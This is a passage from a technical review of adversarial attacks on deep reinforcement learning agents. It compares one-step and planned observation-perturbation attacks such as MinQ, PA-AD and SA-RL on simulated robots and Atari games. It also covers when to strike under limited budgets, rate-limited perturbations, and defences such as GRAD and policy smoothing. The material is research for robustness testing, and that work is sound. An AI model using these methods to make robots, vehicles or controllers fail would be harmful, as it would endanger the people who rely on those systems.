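- If the victim chooses at random among discrete actions, the director outputs one number per action, saying which probabilities should rise and which should fall. The numbers sum to zero, since the probabilities must still sum to one.
- If the victim always takes its highest-rated action, the director names a target action. The actor looks for an observation that rates the target as far above every other action as possible.
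- If actions are continuous, the director names a target such as a set of motor forces, and the actor brings the victim's output as close to it as it can.

In the junction example, the director would choose between "stay", "stall" and "turn" at J and between "return" and "fall" at K. It would learn to choose "turn" and then "fall", and the actor would compute the pixel changes that produce those actions. If the actor can't produce an action within the budget, the director's reward reflects this, and the director learns to choose a different action.

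Sun and colleagues prove that at least one strongest attack pushes the victim as far as the budget allows in every state, so the director has to learn only directions. Suppose the attacker changes the victim's action probabilities in a single state, moving them along a straight line away from the original ones. The victim's value then either falls all the way along the line, rises all the way, or stays the same. If a partial push does harm, a longer one in the same direction therefore does at least as much. The same isn't true of changes to the observations, because a larger change to an image may affect the victim less than a smaller one.

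From this they derive their optimality theorem. For any MDP, fixed victim and budget, the best possible director, combined with the actor, produces a strongest attack on observations. In principle, the smaller search can therefore still find a strongest attack.

The theorem assumes that training finds the best director and that the actor solves its problem exactly. Neither assumption is certain to hold in the experiments. The actor took a single FGSM step, and for victims with stochastic policies it maximised a weighted sum of how far the action probabilities moved and how well the movement matched the requested direction. Sun and colleagues argue that these approximations weaken the attack less than the difficulty of exploring a very large decision process, which PA-AD reduces. As evidence, they report that PA-AD beat SA-RL in most of their tests and that SA-RL found no good attack on the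 Atari games with equal training.

PA-AD's actor uses the gradient of the victim's network, so PA-AD needs more access than SA-RL. Sun and colleagues recommend SA-RL for attackers who can't inspect the victim's network and whose observations have few components. PA-AD suits someone with full access, such as a developer testing their own system.

Attacks on teams of agents can also separate planning from perturbation. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025), a learned policy chooses which agent to attack and which harmful action it should take. A separate step then looks for a perturbation within ε that produces the action.

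Learning an attacker still takes substantial resources, even with these savings. Nie and colleagues point out that it requires additional interaction with the environment, which some applications can't provide, so they correct Q directly instead of training an adversary.

### Planning compared with reacting and knowing

An attacker plans if it accounts for its own later disturbances when it values the next state. Some attackers do this only partially, by searching a few steps ahead or by steering the victim towards a chosen state. Other properties, such as how much an attacker observes and knows, are easy to mistake for planning.

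Researchers who study online algorithms, which must act before seeing all of their input, distinguish oblivious from adaptive adversaries. An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm but not the outcomes of its random choices, so it fixes the whole input in advance. An adaptive adversary sees what the algorithm has done and chooses the next input accordingly. Control engineers similarly distinguish open-loop signals, which are fixed beforehand, from closed-loop signals, which respond to the current state. Choi and colleagues draw the same contrast between their attack policy and a "fire-and-forget" attack.

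An oblivious attacker can plan, and an adaptive one may not. Change the junction example so that an attempt to turn the robot works only half the time, and otherwise the robot stays at J and earns 1. Compare three attackers:

- One fixes a schedule in advance that alternates between "turn" and "fall" and never looks at the robot. An attempt at "fall" does nothing if the robot is still at J. The victim's expected return from J is about −5.1.
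- One watches the robot and tries "turn" again whenever it fails. The return is about −6.4.
- One watches the robot at every step but follows undisturbed Q-values. It stalls the robot forever, and the return is 0.

Watching the robot improves the attacker's plan, but even a plan made without watching does far more damage than an attack that reacts to the robot without planning ahead. If the victim and the environment were both deterministic, an attacker with a complete model could predict every state in advance, so a fixed schedule would do as well as a reactive attack.

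Security researchers also call an attack "adaptive" when it is designed with a particular defence in mind. This sense concerns what the attacker knows, and an attacker can know a great deal without planning. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows the victim's policy, every defence in place and the true state at each moment. Its attack, SHIFT, uses an image generator to create realistic false observations. One version removes a pedestrian from a car's camera view, and another shows the car a consistent but imaginary trip in which it has already passed the crossing. SHIFT cut victims' rewards by more than half in several environments.

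At each step, though, SHIFT steers the generator towards images that lower the victim's undisturbed Q, as MinQ does. Each image has to fit what the victim has already seen, but the attacker doesn't choose it to prepare a later one.

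## How much planning adds in simulated robots and Atari games

The planning gap is the extra loss that the best planned attack causes beyond the best one-step attack. It is zero in some decision processes and arbitrarily large in others. Theory can show which features of a task affect the gap, but its size for a particular victim has to be measured, and the measurements depend heavily on how well each attacker searched for its best attack.

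### When planning adds nothing

Suppose a program recommends one article to each website visitor, and its recommendations don't affect who visits next. The discounted value of the next state is then the same for every action, so it can't affect which action is worst. An attacker that minimises each immediate reward therefore finds the strongest attack, and so does MinQ.

The gap can also be zero when actions do affect later states. MinQ is the first round of policy iteration, so it is already the strongest attack if the second round changes nothing. This happens when the mistake that does the most harm if the attack then stops also does the most harm if the attack continues. Suppose an attempt to make the robot fall in the junction example works only one time in ten. Turning the robot towards the ledge then leaves it with a return of 0.91, while stalling it forever leaves it with 0, so the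 planner stalls the robot, as MinQ does.

Both arguments assume that the victim responds only to its current observation. If the victim has a memory, a false observation can influence its later decisions even when the environment's state is unaffected. *CIVA* (2026) describes an attack on agents that use a learned model of their surroundings and blend each new image into a running memory. It cites this blending as one reason attacks computed one frame at a time struggle to build up an effect, but it presents this as motivation for the attack's design, not as a measured result.

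### When the gap has no limit

Now let falling off the ledge cost C instead of 10. The undisturbed robot never falls, so its values at J and K don't depend on C. MinQ compares the same numbers at J as before and stalls the robot, which leaves a return of 0. The planner turns the robot and makes it fall, which leaves 1 − 0.9C. The gap is therefore

0 − (1 − 0.9C) = 0.9C − 1

which is 8 when C = 10, 89 when C = 100 and 899 when C = 1,000.

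A one-step attacker may even do no harm. Suppose the attacker can't stall the robot, and turning gives a reward of 1.1 instead of 1. MinQ then leaves the robot alone at J, because staying has a value of 10 and turning has a value of 10.1. With C = 10, the planner still lowers the return to 1.1 − 9 = −7.9.

The gap can grow this way only if the possible loss grows too. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, every return lies between 0 and 100, so the gap can't exceed 100. Without discounting, a long episode can have the same effect as a large penalty. In the grid example of Zhang and colleagues, the attacked agent hits a trap repeatedly, and its total reward falls without limit. With their discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 1 on every step would add up to only 10.

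### How each one-step rule falls short

Sun and colleagues give an example in which no attack that satisfies the MinBest rule is optimal. This is their strongest result against a one-step rule, because for the other rules they prove only that some attacks satisfying the rule are not optimal.

In the earlier choice between a safe and a risky route, the attacker can shift the same amount of probability towards either route. MAD can score the two shifts equally, although the shift towards the risky route does more harm.

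Another rule, which Sun and colleagues call MaxWorst, raises the probability of the worst action. Suppose a single decision ends the episode, and the victim chooses rewards of 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The attacker can move 0.2 of probability to the worst action. Moving it from the first action lowers the expected return from 6.8 to 4.8, while moving it from the second lowers the return only to 5.6. MaxWorst treats the two as equally good attacks because both raise the worst action's probability by the same amount.

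This last example has no later step to plan for, and an attacker that minimised the expected return would make the right choice. A planned attack can therefore beat a one-step rule simply because the rule has a poor objective, so a fair comparison has to use the strongest one-step attack available.

### Simulated robots

The most direct comparison uses four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Sun and colleagues attacked the same undefended PPO victims that Zhang and colleagues used, with the same budgets, and averaged each return over 50 episodes. They compared two one-step attacks, MAD and Robust Sarsa, with two learned attackers that plan, SA-RL and PA-AD.

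| Robot | ε | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Both planners beat Robust Sarsa on every robot. The measured gap between Robust Sarsa and the stronger planner was 634 on Hopper, 532 on Walker2d, 1,149 on HalfCheetah and 2,848 on Ant. PA-AD was the stronger planner on every robot except HalfCheetah.

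However, most of the damage did not require planning. Robust Sarsa cut Hopper's return from 3,167 to 794, at which point the agent was already failing at its task. That drop was 79% of the reduction under PA-AD, and the share was 85% on Walker2d, 89% on HalfCheetah and 66% on Ant.

The choice of one-step attack can matter more than planning. Zhang and colleagues also tested the older attack that follows the gradient of a critic. It left HalfCheetah with a score of 5,761, slightly more than the 5,486 under random noise. SA-RL lowered the score by 6,421 more than this attack did, which is more than five times its advantage over Robust Sarsa.

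### Atari games

In the Atari tests, Sun and colleagues attacked seven deep Q-network victims and six victims trained with A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together. They averaged each return over 1,000 episodes. The table gives the deep Q-network results, and its last column shows the best one-step attack's reduction in return as a share of PA-AD's reduction.

| Game | ε | No attack | Best one-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD | One-step share |
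|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 | 57% |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 | 83% |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 | 88% |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 | 88% |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 | over 99% |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 | 62% |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 26 | 202 | 0 | 89% |

PA-AD did the most damage in all 13 tests, but its lead varied widely. In Seaquest, its 33-point lead is smaller than the sampling error, so it isn't evidence of a gap. In Boxing and Alien, PA-AD removed much of the score that the one-step attacks had left. Against the A2C victims, the one-step share ranged from 61% in Alien to 98% in Seaquest.

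Some of these gaps are small because the score can't go any lower. PA-AD reached the lowest possible score in Pong, −21, so the gap could not have exceeded 7 points however well the attacker planned. The gap also depends on the attack budget. It is zero when there is no budget, and it would disappear again at a budget large enough for one-step attacks to reach the minimum score too. It is therefore largest somewhere in between, and the gap at one budget doesn't show how much planning adds in that game overall. Sun and colleagues varied the budget in several of the games and found PA-AD ahead at every budget they tested.

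All the budgets in the table limit the attacker to changes so small that converting the input to an 8-bit image would erase them. These tests therefore show what a planner can do with direct access to the network's input, not what it can do by altering the picture on a screen.

Another experiment by Sun and colleagues helps explain why one-step attacks do so well. They picked wrong answers at random and tried to make a network give them, using 100 gradient steps. With a budget of 0.005, this worked 15% of the time on an image classifier and 100% of the time on a Pong victim with a similar network. They suggest that deep Q-networks are easier to mislead because their training doesn't separate the values of different actions. If an attacker can already cause any action, planning only helps it choose a better one, which may add little in a game where most wrong actions seriously harm the victim.

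The strongest one-step attack was usually a version of MinBest that carries part of each gradient step's direction into the next. MinQ has a better objective in theory but was often weaker, leaving the Boxing victim with 88 of its 96 points. This is probably because MinQ often couldn't make the victim take the worst action on such a small budget, whereas MinBest only has to steer it away from the best one.

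### A planner is only as strong as its search

SA-RL is optimal in theory, but it left the Pong victim with 20 of its 21 points and had no effect on the Freeway victim. It trained for as many steps as PA-AD but did about as much damage in these games as random noise. If Sun and colleagues had tested no other planner, the planning gap would have been negative in every Atari game.

Since a planner can always copy a one-step attack, a negative measured gap means that the planner has not found the best attack.

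SA-RL can also be weaker than PA-AD when observations are small. In cart-pole, which has four numbers in each observation, the two ended up equally strong. In mountain car, which has two, PA-AD reduced the victim's return to −199.45, close to the minimum of −200, while SA-RL reduced it only to −128 in the same number of training steps. Sun and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards. The victim loses a point on every step until it reaches the top of the hill, so most perturbations don't change the reward the attacker receives, and PA-AD has fewer perturbations to explore.

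SA-RL is also very sensitive to its training settings. On Walker2d, Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of learning rates and other settings. Only one of them brought the victim's return down to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the 4,472 it earned without an attack. With PA-AD, about 10% of the settings brought the return down to between 500 and 1,000, and another 10% to between 1,000 and 2,000. The 1,086 in the table for SA-RL is therefore a rare success. With typical settings, SA-RL did less damage than random noise, which reduced the return to 3,007.

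### How much of the difference is foresight

Planning can't explain all of PA-AD's lead over other attacks. PA-AD uses the gradients of the victim's network, and its actor is designed to change the victim's behaviour as much as possible, so even before training it works much like MAD. On Ant, it already reduced the victim's return considerably at the start of training, when SA-RL was adding little more than random noise.

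The code that Sun and colleagues used strengthened this effect. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) point out in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that this code attacked robots with an objective recommended for discrete actions. The objective rewards the actor for how much behaviour changes as well as for following the director, which makes it harder to tell how much of PA-AD's damage came from the director's plan.

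Comparing SA-RL with Robust Sarsa avoids this problem. Only Robust Sarsa, the one-step attack, uses the victim's gradients, so access to gradients can't explain why SA-RL did more damage on all four robots. The difference was 158 points on Hopper, 250 on Walker2d, 1,149 on HalfCheetah and 1,140 on Ant. The Walker2d difference is only about twice its sampling error, but the other three are clear.

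The two attackers still differ in more than foresight, since they learn in different ways and needed separate tuning. Nie and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of foresight in tests on a four-legged robot, where attacks using corrected action values did far more damage than ordinary MinQ. Those attacks altered actions rather than observations, so the size of that gap doesn't apply to the robots in the table.

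### Every victim needs its own attacker settings

Settings that produce a strong attacker against one victim may produce a weak one against another. Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers with 432 combinations of settings against agents from each of six defence methods. They listed the strongest 5% for each defence, about 22 combinations, and found little overlap between the lists. A tester who reuses settings from an earlier paper may therefore conclude that a victim is robust when the attacker was badly tuned.

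They responded by testing each agent against 2,328 learned attackers: 1,296 PA-AD, 600 SA-RL and 432 Robust Sarsa. Earlier work typically used between 30 and 200. Robust Sarsa counts as learned here because it trains a value function, but it chooses each perturbation without planning later ones.

With this much tuning, planning no longer had a consistent advantage. The main results cover six defences on each of three robots, or 18 cases. Robust Sarsa was the strongest attack in 10 of them, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one. The number of attempts can't explain Robust Sarsa's lead, since it had the fewest. It also trained for at most 1 million steps, compared with 2 million for the planners.

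In one case on Walker2d, Robust Sarsa reduced the return to 1,624, while the best PA-AD attacker left it at 3,737 and the best SA-RL attacker left it at 4,701. The best possible planned attack would leave a return of 1,624 or lower, so all of the nearly 1,900 trained planners fell short of it by at least 2,100 points.

All 18 cases involved victims trained to resist attacks, so they don't overturn the earlier results on undefended robots, but they do show how uncertain a measured gap can be. Poor search makes an attack look weaker than it could be, so an undertrained planner makes the gap look too small and a badly tuned one-step attack makes it look too large. In the robot tests by Sun and colleagues, the PA-AD result was the best of 50 attackers and the Robust Sarsa result was the best of 30. Andam and colleagues tried 144 combinations of settings for Robust Sarsa, each with three random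 seeds. A search that large on the undefended robots might narrow the gap, but more tuning could also strengthen the planners.

Older comparisons are therefore more reliable when they report that a planned attack succeeded than when they report that it failed. The return of −2,580 on Ant proves that an attack at least that strong exists. We learn very little from a planner's failure to beat a one-step attack unless the tester tried a wide range of planner settings on that victim.

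Averaging returns over attackers can also hide an agent's worst failures. Andam and colleagues ranked five agents by their returns under 432 PA-AD attackers. The agent with the best mean and median returns collapsed under a few of the attackers, while another agent never did. They recommend reporting the lowest return, or the average return under the most damaging few percent of attackers.

Testing this thoroughly took about 8,292 processor-hours per robot for six defence methods, not counting the time spent tuning the defences. Andam and colleagues also tried a search that needed less computation, drawing up to 56 Robust Sarsa settings at random. The attacks it found came closer to the strongest ones as the number of settings grew, but never beat those from the full search.

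Many evaluations don't include a planner. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) introduces a software library for comparing attacks and defences, and tests it on 192 combinations in a lunar-landing game and a highway-driving simulator. Its three gradient attacks are FGSM, PGD and a method that changes only the most influential parts of an observation. Each computes its perturbation from the current observation alone, so a victim that withstands all three could still be vulnerable to an attacker that plans.

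## Limits that link the steps: when to strike and how fast to change

Under a per-step budget, using a perturbation now never rules out another one later, but under two other kinds of limit it can. One caps the number or total size of the perturbations in an episode. The other requires each perturbation to stay close to the previous one. Under either limit, the attacker's current choice affects which perturbations it can use later, which gives it a further reason to plan.

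Such limits often describe a real attacker better than ε alone. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their surroundings, includes attacks on every n-th frame, because an attacker may lack the computing power, bandwidth or sensor access to disturb all frames. An attacker that strikes rarely is also harder to detect.

### What one more strike is worth

An attacker with a limited number of strikes needs to plan even when the victim's actions don't affect later states. Suppose an attacker can spoil only one recommendation by the program that recommends one article to each website visitor. Two visitors are left, and each is equally likely to be worth 1 or 5. If the first is worth 1, the attacker should wait, because the second is worth 3 on average. With no limit on strikes, it would spoil both.

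When actions do affect later states, the value of a strike also depends on how many will follow it. The junction example shows how much:

| Strikes left | Value at J | Best strike at J | Value at K | Best strike at K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | none | 10 | none |
| 1 | 9 | stall | −10 | fall |
| 2 | −8 | turn | −10 | fall |

From J, the victim loses at most 1 if the attacker strikes once. It loses 1.9 if the attacker stalls it twice in a row, and 18 if the attacker turns it and then makes it fall, which is as much as it loses under an unlimited attack. A second strike therefore raises the largest possible loss from 1 to 18, so the attacker can't score each step separately and strike at the steps with the highest scores.

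To solve the problem exactly, the attacker adds the number of strikes left, k, to its state. At every step it compares two quantities:

Wait: Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γVₖ(s′)]

Strike: min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γVₖ₋₁(s′)]

Vₖ(s) is the smaller of the two. Waiting keeps all k strikes for the next state, and striking leaves k − 1. The table comes from solving this for k = 0, then 1, then 2.

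### Rules for timing

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, posed the problem as a choice of on-off switches b₁, …, b_L and perturbations δ₁, …, δ_L that minimise the victim's return, with at most Γ switches on. An episode of L steps has 2ᴸ possible settings of the switches, so they replaced the exact problem with a rule of thumb. Their strategically-timed attack measures how strongly the victim prefers its favourite action to its least favourite one,

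c(s) = max over a of π(a | s) − min over a of π(a | s)

and strikes whenever c(s) reaches a threshold β. In Pong, the victim hardly cares which way it moves while the ball is far away, but has a strong preference when the ball is about to reach its paddle. At those moments the attacker computes a perturbation that leads the victim to take its least favourite action. For deep Q-networks, a softmax first converts the Q-values into probabilities.

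Across five Atari games, striking at about 25% of the steps did as much damage on average as striking at all of them. The threshold controls how often the attacker strikes but doesn't guarantee a particular number of strikes.

In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) attacked only when the victim's own estimate of V exceeded 1.4, reasoning that a high value in Pong means the victim is about to score. This took about 120 perturbations per episode and was very effective. Attacking every tenth frame took about 125 and did much less damage, so the improvement came from the timing.

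Under both rules, the attacker decides when to strike based on how an undisturbed victim would fare, and both rules fail in the junction example. With a softmax of the undisturbed Q-values, c is about 0.27 at J and almost exactly 1 at K. With β = 0.5, the attacker waits for the robot to reach the ledge, which it never does without interference. With β = 0.2, the attacker strikes at J but induces the action with the lowest Q-value, which stalls the robot. The rule of Kos and Song doesn't distinguish J from K, because both have a value of 10.

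### Predicting before striking

An attacker can avoid this mistake by predicting where its perturbations will take the victim. Lin and colleagues' second method, the enchanting attack, lures the victim to a chosen state in H steps:

1. A video-prediction model forecasts the frames that would follow from a sequence of actions.
2. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 that end closest to the target, and samples new ones resembling those, over several rounds.
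3. It perturbs the current observation so that the victim takes the first action of the best sequence.
4. It observes the result and plans again from the new state.

For H below 40, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. The targets were states that random actions had reached, so the experiment measured how well the attack could steer the victim, not how much harm it could do. The attack also has to perturb the victim's observation at every step on the way to the target. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, replaced the target state with a reward that the attacker chooses, and trained a network whose perturbations made Pong agents aim for the centre of the opponent's line.

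Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used prediction to decide when to strike. Their critical-point attack predicts the state M steps ahead for every possible sequence of N forced actions, where M is at least N. It uses a measure of danger, T, to compare each predicted state with the one the victim would have reached undisturbed. If the difference in T exceeds a threshold Δ, the attacker strikes for N steps in a row. Otherwise, it moves on one step and repeats the calculation.

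In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, T was the car's distance from the centre of the road. The critical-point attack tried 200 steering angles and looked three steps ahead. One strike was enough to cause a crash or a loss of control, and the attack identified critical moments with 81.5% accuracy. On a version of the task with seven steering angles, strategic timing needed about 80 strikes in a 400-step episode. It tended to strike on straight stretches, where the victim had strong preferences because it could earn a lot of reward, while the critical-point attack struck near corners, where the car was unstable.

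The difference was smaller in Atari games. The critical-point attack needed two strikes in both Pong and Breakout, while strategic timing needed six in Pong and five in Breakout. The critical-point attack also requires someone who knows the task well enough to define T. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried using predicted reward instead, but the predictions became inaccurate over longer horizons.

The critical-point attack would find "turn, then fall" in the junction example with N = 2 but not with N = 1, because neither strike does much alone. However, trying all sequences takes much more computation as N grows. With 200 options per step, there are 40,000 combinations for two strikes and 8 million for three.

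### Learning when to strike

Sun, Zhang and colleagues also trained an attacker that needs no measure of danger. This "antagonist" receives the negative of the victim's reward, and at each step it outputs whether to strike and which action to make the victim take. Once it has used all N strikes, the training procedure blocks any more until the episode ends. It needed three strikes in Pong and Breakout. In simulated robot tasks, it needed one for Hopper, two for an inverted pendulum, three for Walker2d and five for HalfCheetah.

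The antagonist's input doesn't include the number of strikes left, which can lead it to choose badly. Suppose attempts to turn the robot at J sometimes fail. An attacker that starts with two strikes should try to turn the robot. If that fails, it should use its last strike to stall the robot, because a second attempt to turn it would leave no strike for the ledge. An attacker that sees only the robot's location can't tell whether it has two strikes left or one.

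*Less is More* (2024) applies a similar method to driving policies. In most cases, the learned attacker caused collisions in more than 70% of episodes within three or four strikes, or about 10% of the steps. Attackers trained with a higher cap on strikes performed better but did not consistently use more strikes. *Less is More* attributes the improvement to exploration, since an attacker allowed more strikes experiences more situations while it learns.

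In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each attack on a team of agents lasts several steps, and the attacker must choose when to start. A network predicts the total loss of value from an attack starting at each of the next L steps, and the attacker favours the starting steps with the largest predicted losses. Unlike a fixed threshold, this method compares the present step with later ones.

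Learned timing doesn't always help, but it did in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied an attacker that jams the signal between a controller and a machine, so that the motors keep repeating their last command. The attacker is penalized for time spent jamming. A greedy version jams only if a forecast one tick ahead shows the machine moving further from balance. Against a standard controller on a simulated quadrotor, the greedy attacker failed to cause a crash in 42% of episodes. When it succeeded, it needed 2.7 times as much jamming as the learned attacker, which always succeeded. The greedy rule excludes jams near balance that do nothing at first but are needed to push the machine out of balance. Those jams serve the same purpose as turning the robot at J.

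On the pendulum and cart-pole with the same type of controller, the learned attacker jammed continuously from the first time step, since waiting for a better moment had no benefit.

Haroon and colleagues also prove that, for a given number of jammed ticks, the upper bound on their measure of instability is highest when all the jammed ticks are consecutive. Each jammed tick can multiply the measure by at most a fixed factor, while each undisturbed interval lets the controller shrink it. Because this result concerns only the upper bound, it doesn't prove that an unbroken attack is always the most damaging.

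### Spending a total amount

A limit on the total size of perturbations lets the attacker choose between a few large ones and many small ones. Lee and colleagues compared two attacks that perturb a victim's actions. Their myopic attack has a budget of b at each step, while their look-ahead attack can divide a total budget of B = bH in any way over a window of H steps. The look-ahead attack simulates the window in a copy of the environment, computes a perturbation for each step from the gradient of the victim's estimated reward, and scales the sequence to fit the budget. It then applies the first perturbation, subtracts the amount used from the budget, and replans the remaining steps.

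In Lunar Lander, where the victim lands a spacecraft, a budget of B = 3 over H = 5 steps gave the myopic attack 0.6 per step, which had little effect. The look-ahead attack lowered the victim's reward with the same total budget. At B = 5 both attacks did damage, and at larger budgets the advantage of looking ahead shrank as both neared their maximum effect. Each comparison used only ten episodes.

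Spreading the budget over many steps usually did more damage than concentrating it on a few, because the victim could recover between large perturbations. This agrees with Haroon and colleagues' argument for unbroken attacks.

The published look-ahead algorithm simulates future steps using the victim's undisturbed actions, so it only allocates the budget among states the victim would have visited anyway. In the junction example, the simulated robot would never leave J, and the attacker would never discover the ledge. The improvement over the myopic attack therefore seems to come from allocating the budget better, not from steering the victim into danger.

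A defender can also use a limit on the attacker's total budget. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds random noise to the agent's observations and derives a lower bound on the agent's average return under any attack within a given total budget. In Pong and cart-pole, this bound was higher than the return undefended agents earned under attack. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtains higher bounds for the same kind of budget, most clearly in Freeway. More noise makes an agent more robust, but too much lowers its reward.

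### A limit on the rate of change

With only a per-step budget, an attacker can push a robot hard to the left at one step and hard to the right at the next. Wind doesn't behave like that, and neither do most faulty sensors. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore add a second limit. If p(t) is the perturbation at step t, the attacker must satisfy both

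‖p(t)‖ ≤ ε and ‖p(t) − p(t+1)‖ ≤ ε̄

Perturbations are temporally coupled if they change by at most ε̄ from one step to the next. Each perturbation has size at most ε, so two of them can differ by at most 2ε, and the limit on change has no effect once ε̄ reaches 2ε. At ε̄ = ε/5, the attacker needs ten steps to go from a full push in one direction to a full push in the opposite direction.

Stealth is another reason to change perturbations slowly, and *CIVA* lists smoothness over time among the properties of a good attack. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) similarly limits how fast the environment's parameters can change.

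The attacker's choices now depend on its last perturbation as well as on where the victim is. Suppose each perturbation in the junction example is a number between −1 and 1, turning the robot takes +1, and making it fall takes −1. With ε̄ = 0.2, an attacker that has just turned the robot can lower the perturbation only to 0.8 at the ledge, so the robot returns safely. If the last perturbation had been −0.9, the attacker could have made it fall. Because the same position can have a value of −10 or a much higher one depending on the last perturbation, the attacker must include p(t) in its state to plan properly.

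### GRAD: training against a population of attackers

Liang and colleagues' defence, GRAD, treats training as a game in which the attacker gains whatever the agent loses. It keeps a growing population on each side:

1. Play every agent against every attacker and record the average returns.
2. From these results, compute a mixture of agents and a mixture of attackers such that neither side would gain by changing its own mixture.
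3. Train a new agent against attackers drawn from their mixture.
4. Train a new attacker, within ε and ε̄, against agents drawn from theirs.
5. Add both to the populations and repeat.

A new agent can't do well by beating only the latest attacker, because earlier attackers stay in the population. Liang and colleagues prove that the process reaches an approximate equilibrium when episodes have a fixed length and a finite number of actions. Their experiments used robots with continuous actions, which the proof doesn't cover.

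They tested GRAD on five simulated robots: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. They usually set ε̄ to ε/5, trained attackers from scratch against each finished agent, and reported the median of ten training runs. Under PA-AD attacks on observations with the rate limit, GRAD's average return was 45% higher than that of the strongest competing defence. When the attacker altered Humanoid's actions instead, GRAD led by 40% with the rate limit and 17% without it.

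In another test, each perturbation had to stay close to the mean of the last ten, not just the last one:

| Robot | Alternating training | WocaR-PPO | GRAD | GRAD's lead over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 | 23% |
| Walker2d | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 | 20% |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 | 5% |
| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 | 12% |
| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 | 36% |

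GRAD was ahead on every robot, but by less than the 45% in the main test.

Some of GRAD's advantage may come from longer training. It trained for 10 million steps on the three simpler robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the defences that alternately train an agent and an attacker had between 2 million and 10 million. The attackers may also have been weaker than they could have been, because their input was the current state and they could track their last perturbation only indirectly, through a small memory inside the network.

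### Why would a tighter limit strengthen an attack?

Liang and colleagues also varied ε̄ in attacks on WocaR-PPO, a defence that trains on estimates of the worst case. The attack was strongest at ε̄ = 0.02, and the victim's return rose as they loosened the limit. GRAD agents did about equally well at every limit tested.

This can't be true of the best possible attacks, because every attack that satisfies ε̄ = 0.02 also satisfies any looser limit. As with a negative planning gap, the attackers trained under looser limits must have missed an available attack.

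Liang and colleagues offer two explanations. A steady push in one direction may be harder for a robot to balance against than pushes that alternate. A tighter limit also leaves fewer perturbations to search through at each step. The first explains why good attacks might change slowly, but an unrestricted attacker could push steadily too. We also need the second to explain why the unrestricted attacker does worse. By ruling out faster changes, the limit must make slowly changing attacks easier to find during training.

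Results from other attacks fit this account, though none is a direct test of it. Kos and Song computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reused it in between, which worked as well in Pong as computing one for each frame. Keeping a perturbation constant for a while may therefore weaken the attack little. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* trains a network to link each perturbation to earlier ones, without limiting how fast they change, and improves on earlier reward-based attacks by only about 3%. The improvement would probably be larger if linked perturbations were much more harmful in themselves.

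Tighter limits don't always make the search easier. In *Less is More*, the attacker learned better with a higher cap on strikes. One could test the search explanation directly by taking an attacker trained at ε̄ = 0.02, removing the limit, and continuing training. If the search is the problem, the victim's return should stay low or fall further.

A temporally coupled attack within ε is also an ordinary attack within ε, so its success shows that WocaR-PPO was weaker against ordinary attacks than earlier tests had suggested. A tester can treat ε̄ as another training setting, try several values, and count the victim's lowest return at each value as a result for every looser limit too.

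### TCRL: a limit that loosens

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study agents that must earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a threshold. Their limit on the rate of change grows during the episode:

ε̄(t) = ε̄(t−1) + α‖p(t−1)‖

Here α is between 0 and 1, and the change from p(t−1) to p(t) may be at most ε̄(t). Every nonzero perturbation loosens this limit, which never tightens again. Suppose ε = 1, α = 0.1 and ε̄ starts at 0.2. Once the perturbations reach full size, ε̄ passes 2, the largest possible change between steps, within 18 steps. For the rest of a long episode, only the ordinary per-step budget limits the attacker.

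The TCRL defence trains a critic to estimate the highest safety cost an attacker could cause, and requires that estimate to stay below the threshold. It also discourages correlation between rewards at successive steps and sudden changes in the reward distribution.

The paper's formulas for the critic contradict each other. The paper defines the worst case as the present cost plus the *highest* future cost among the actions an attacker could cause, but the critic's training loss and the convergence proof use the *lowest*. If the two possible actions lead to future costs of 0 and 10, the definition uses 10 and the loss uses 0, so a critic trained with the printed loss would learn the best case. The convergence argument works for either version, and it is unclear from the formulas which one produced the results.

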